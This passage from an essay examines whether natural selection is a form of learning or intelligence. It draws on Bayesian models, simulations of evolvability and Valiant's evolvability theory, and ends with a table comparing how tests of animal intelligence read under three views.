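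Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, adds that the identity holds only for selection without mutation. Suppose a tenth of each type's offspring mutate into the other type. A's share is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, instead of the 75% given by Bayes' theorem. This objection is less damaging than it looks because, as Iacovacci acknowledges, Akyıldız showed in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) that selection with mutation matches another Bayesian calculation, one for tracking something that may change between observations. A doctor who thought there was a 10% chance that one illness had given way to the other since the test would also lower her estimate from 75% to 70%. But nothing ensures that bacteria mutate at the same rate as their environment changes.

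Iacovacci prefers to treat each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated subject. The method divides the change in average fitness into two parts. Selection contributes the variance in fitness divided by the average, and mutation contributes its average effect, weighted by the parents' fitness. In the example, selection adds 0.5 to an average fitness of 2 and mutation subtracts 0.1, so the average rises to 2.4. The comparison is apt because each mutant does live or die, but a scientist would repeat an experiment before drawing a conclusion, whereas a population usually loses even a helpful mutation by chance soon after it appears.

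### Evolution that gets better at evolving

The identity with Bayes' theorem concerns types that already exist. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) makes a bolder claim about the types that mutation will produce next. Learning theory explains how a system can acquire knowledge through many small adjustments, each driven by reward or punishment, and then use that knowledge in new situations. Selection also works by small adjustments, some of which alter how genes affect one another and so change which variants are likely to arise. If past environments had something in common, selection might build it into these gene interactions, and later mutations would be more likely to help.

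In *Intelligent design without a creator?*, Watson (2017) describes an animal that would benefit from being taller. If its front and back legs vary independently, it needs several mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off than one with none. If earlier selection has linked the legs' growth, one mutation can lengthen all four. Watson concludes that evolution has become smarter with experience, but he denies that it thinks ahead.

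Two sets of simulations suggest that it is too simple to say that selection can't prepare organisms for environments they haven't met. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, describe this as the conventional view. The reasoning behind it is that a benefit nobody has had yet can't have helped anyone's ancestors to survive.

In the first, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008, *Facilitated Variation*) evolved small logic circuits with four inputs and one output. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 input combinations for which its output was correct. One goal was to switch the output on if exactly one of the first two inputs was on, or exactly one of the last two. Some populations had the same goal for 100,000 generations. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations to a related one, such as one requiring the first two inputs to match instead of differ.

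The populations with changing goals soon needed only one or two mutations to adapt to each goal they had faced before, often within a single generation. Populations that had evolved under only one goal took about twelve times as many generations to adapt to a new one. The researchers then mixed the two kinds of circuit in equal numbers and gave them goals new to both, in which one part was different and the rest stayed the same. Descendants of the circuits from changing environments took over in about 70% of runs. When the goals were completely random, each kind was equally likely to take over.

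The result with random goals matters most here because it shows that the circuits had become adaptable to goals built like the earlier ones, but not to goals in general. In a parallel experiment with simulated RNA molecules, a history of changing goals helped with new combinations of familiar parts but made no significant difference when a part was unfamiliar.

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated a network of genes that controls how an organism develops. They pictured the organisms as insects with four features, such as front wings, each with two possible forms. Selection favoured three insects in turn from a family of eight. When the favoured insect changed every two generations, the network came to produce a single insect that combined the most common form of each feature and matched none of the three. When it changed every 4 million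 generations, the network produced only the first favoured insect. When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three and occasionally three others from the family that selection had never favoured.

The network produced all eight only when connections between genes reduced fitness, so that selection favoured having few of them. Without this pressure, it first got better at producing the unseen insects, then got worse at them while still improving at the three it had been selected to produce. Machine-learning researchers call this over-fitting and prevent it in much the same way, by penalising complicated models.

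This is impressive evidence that selection can generalise, but the researchers chose environments that suited it. The insects' features varied independently, so a preference for few connections happened to be right. Kouvaris and colleagues warn that such preferences are not guaranteed to work. They also represented the population by one average genotype, which changed whenever a mutation made it fitter. This leaves out chance and competition between lineages, and makes evolution look more like an ordinary learning program than it may be.

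In the first simulation, it was the lineage that adapted to a new goal, through mutation, rather than any individual circuit. The simulated insects come closer to posing a problem for tests on individuals. If a network tends to produce a form that suits an environment its ancestors never met, an animal born with that form could succeed there on its first attempt without working anything out.

### What selection cannot learn

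Even if selection is a way of learning, it may be unable to learn some things that other learners can. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made this precise in a 2009 paper on evolvability. In his model, every combination of conditions has a best response, and an organism's genes give it a rule for responding. Mutation produces a limited number of variants of the rule. Each variant goes through a limited number of experiences, and selection acts only on its overall score. Valiant proved that everything selection can achieve under these limits is also learnable in the ordinary sense, but not the reverse.

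Suppose there are 20 conditions, each present half the time and independent of the others. An animal should hide when an odd number of a particular seven are present, but it doesn't know which seven. A learner who can examine individual cases can treat each one as an equation, and a couple of dozen are usually enough to find the seven by algebra. Selection can't do this because it acts only on a rule's overall score. A rule based on the wrong set of conditions gives the right response exactly half the time, even if six of the seven are correct, so the score doesn't improve until all seven are right, and there are 77,520 possible sets to try.

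Selection can find simpler rules in this model, such as hiding when three particular conditions are all present, because partly correct versions score better than chance. Real organisms may rarely face anything like the odd-number problem, but the restriction still identifies a real difference between selection and other learners. An animal that falls ill after one meal can connect the illness with that meal, but selection acts only on how many offspring the animal leaves, which depends on everything that happened to it.

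### Blind variation

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the comparison from the other direction, arguing that human thought works like selection because every real gain in knowledge rests on blind variation and selective retention. By "blind" he meant that a trial isn't already guided by what it will discover, though it needn't be random. He saw perception as a safe substitute for bumping into things. A ship's sonar, for example, sends out pulses blindly, and the echoes reveal rocks before the hull hits them. In his view, thinking also replaces dangerous trials with harmless ones, and the knowledge that makes this possible came from earlier trial and error.

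Campbell's claim is hard to test. If a guess turns out well, he can credit part of its success to earlier knowledge and call the rest blind. The odd-number problem looks like a counterexample, because someone who solves it by algebra finds the right seven conditions without trying a wrong set. Campbell could reply that people discovered algebra by trial and error. That may well be true of its origin, but it doesn't explain how the method finds the answer each time.

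*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that applies to both selection and thought. In its "Survival Game", a subject keeps trying until it succeeds, and fewer failures count as more intelligence. The paper introduces the game by imagining a species whose members queue outside a room and enter one at a time to answer a question. Any member that answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes as soon as one answers correctly. A species that loses 500 members before one succeeds therefore gets the same score as a person who fails 500 times before succeeding.

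The score distinguishes some cases that the measure in bits could not. The worker who tries a machine's 1,024 settings in random order will fail about 512 times on average before finding the right one, while the engineer who reads the wiring diagram won't fail at all. Zhan and colleagues also define three levels of intelligence. A subject is at the lowest level if the mean and variance of its number of failures are both infinite, and at the highest if both are finite. In early 2025 they placed most AI systems at the lowest level for complex tasks, but much stronger systems have appeared since.

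However, a ready-made response also produces no failures. A cockroach that runs from its first toad has a perfect score because earlier cockroaches failed, and those failures don't appear in its record. The score therefore needs the same correction for built-in knowledge that Chollet proposed. It also depends on whether we count options rejected in thought as failures. An engineer who rejected 500 settings in her head before touching a switch would have 500 failures if we did, and none otherwise.

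### How far the contrast survives

The best reason to keep selection and prediction apart is that a predictor can reject an idea by thinking about it, whereas selection works only through actual outcomes. A doctor can give up a wrong diagnosis without anyone dying, but a population can reduce its share of B's only if B's die or leave fewer young than A's. A doctor can also consider an illness that nobody has had yet, whereas selection can't act on a variant until something is born with it. Selection could still be a kind of learning, because the rat at the lever also has to wait for actual results.

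A second reply is that selection learns only from conditions it has already met. This separates selection from intelligence less than it seems to, because people also generalise from past experience and do badly at problems that have nothing in common with earlier ones. A better contrast is that selection tends to lose what is no longer useful, while people can keep it if they understand why it might be needed again. When Parter and colleagues kept the goal constant and slightly favoured smaller circuits, the circuits lost much of their readiness for change within a few tens of generations. A family that hasn't seen a flood for 30 years may still keep sandbags because it understands what a flood would do.

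Some philosophers of biology go further and deny that natural selection optimises any definite quantity. Suppose some bacteria release an enzyme that helps all the bacteria nearby digest food. If p is the share that release it, let the fitness of those bacteria be 1 + 2p and the fitness of the rest be 2 + 2p. The bacteria that don't release the enzyme are always fitter by 1, so they take over. Average fitness is 2 + p, so selection steadily lowers it from nearly 3 to 2 as they spread. Sexual reproduction can also lower average fitness by breaking up combinations of genes that work well together.

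This is a good argument against treating evolution as an agent that wants high fitness. It doesn't separate selection from intelligence, though, because intelligent people can make one another worse off too. If everyone at a concert stands up to see better, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable. Selection can also improve a particular trait, such as how sharply an eye forms an image, without maximising anything across the whole population.

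These replies are compatible with a middle view, on which selection and intelligence differ in how much of the testing happens in a model instead of the world. Dennett's four creatures suggest such a scale. Bacteria do all their testing in the world. An aircraft designer might reject 990 of 1,000 wing shapes on a computer and another nine in a wind tunnel, and then build the last. There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of testing, because a wind tunnel tests a model wing in real air.

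The middle view seems right about prediction but not about intelligence as a whole. A farmer who compares a hundred planting plans by horoscope does a lot of testing in a model, but the model is worthless. An expert may see the right answer at once and consider nothing else. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, addresses the problem of worthless models by counting both the accuracy of a system's predictions and its ability to benefit from them. Intelligence in the working sense also depends on how unfamiliar the situation is. The rat that discovers the lever finds something new, even though it does all its testing in the world rather than in a model.

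The bacteria are a problem for the working definition. If a whole lineage counts as a system, it can find a solution that nobody supplied, and it would be arbitrary to deny it any intelligence. Whether the system is intelligent depends on what we include in it, as with the thermostat and its designer. The contrast between fitness and intelligence is still useful because we usually want to know whether an individual wasp or crow worked something out, and we can't tell that from what its lineage learned.

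Most of the tests still work on all three views, but their results mean different things.

| Evidence | If selection is not intelligence | If selection is a kind of intelligence | If the difference is one of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect product | Doesn't favour either explanation | Shows that something optimised it, but not which system | Doesn't show where the testing took place |
| Too little time for selection | Counts against selection | Counts against learning by the lineage | Limits how many real trials the lineage could have made |
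| An individual improves with practice | Favours intelligence | Shows that the individual learned, as well as its lineage | Shows testing in the world within one lifetime |
| A rat presses less after its food turns bad, before tasting it in the test | Favours prediction | Shows that the rat itself predicts | Shows that the rat used a model |
| Altering an internal forecast changes the choice | Favours prediction | Shows which system makes the forecast | Shows that the model affects the choice |

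If selection is a kind of intelligence, evidence of selection no longer counts against intelligence. Evidence that a recipe improved without any cook understanding it would then show only that the intelligence wasn't in a cook. The objection weakens tests on individual animals much less, because they were always about what the individual could do.

On every view, success in new conditions needs to be weighed more carefully as evidence. Suppose an animal that works things out would pass a test 70% of the time, and one with only inherited responses would pass 5% of the time. A pass then favours working it out by 14 to 1. But if the test recombines situations the animal's ancestors faced, inherited responses might generalise as the simulated insects did and succeed 35% of the time, which would reduce the ratio to 2 to 1.

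An experimenter can guard against this by breaking a rule that held throughout the selection history, instead of rearranging familiar parts. The crossed cords may do this for raccoons by breaking the rule that pulling on something moves whatever lies nearest to it.
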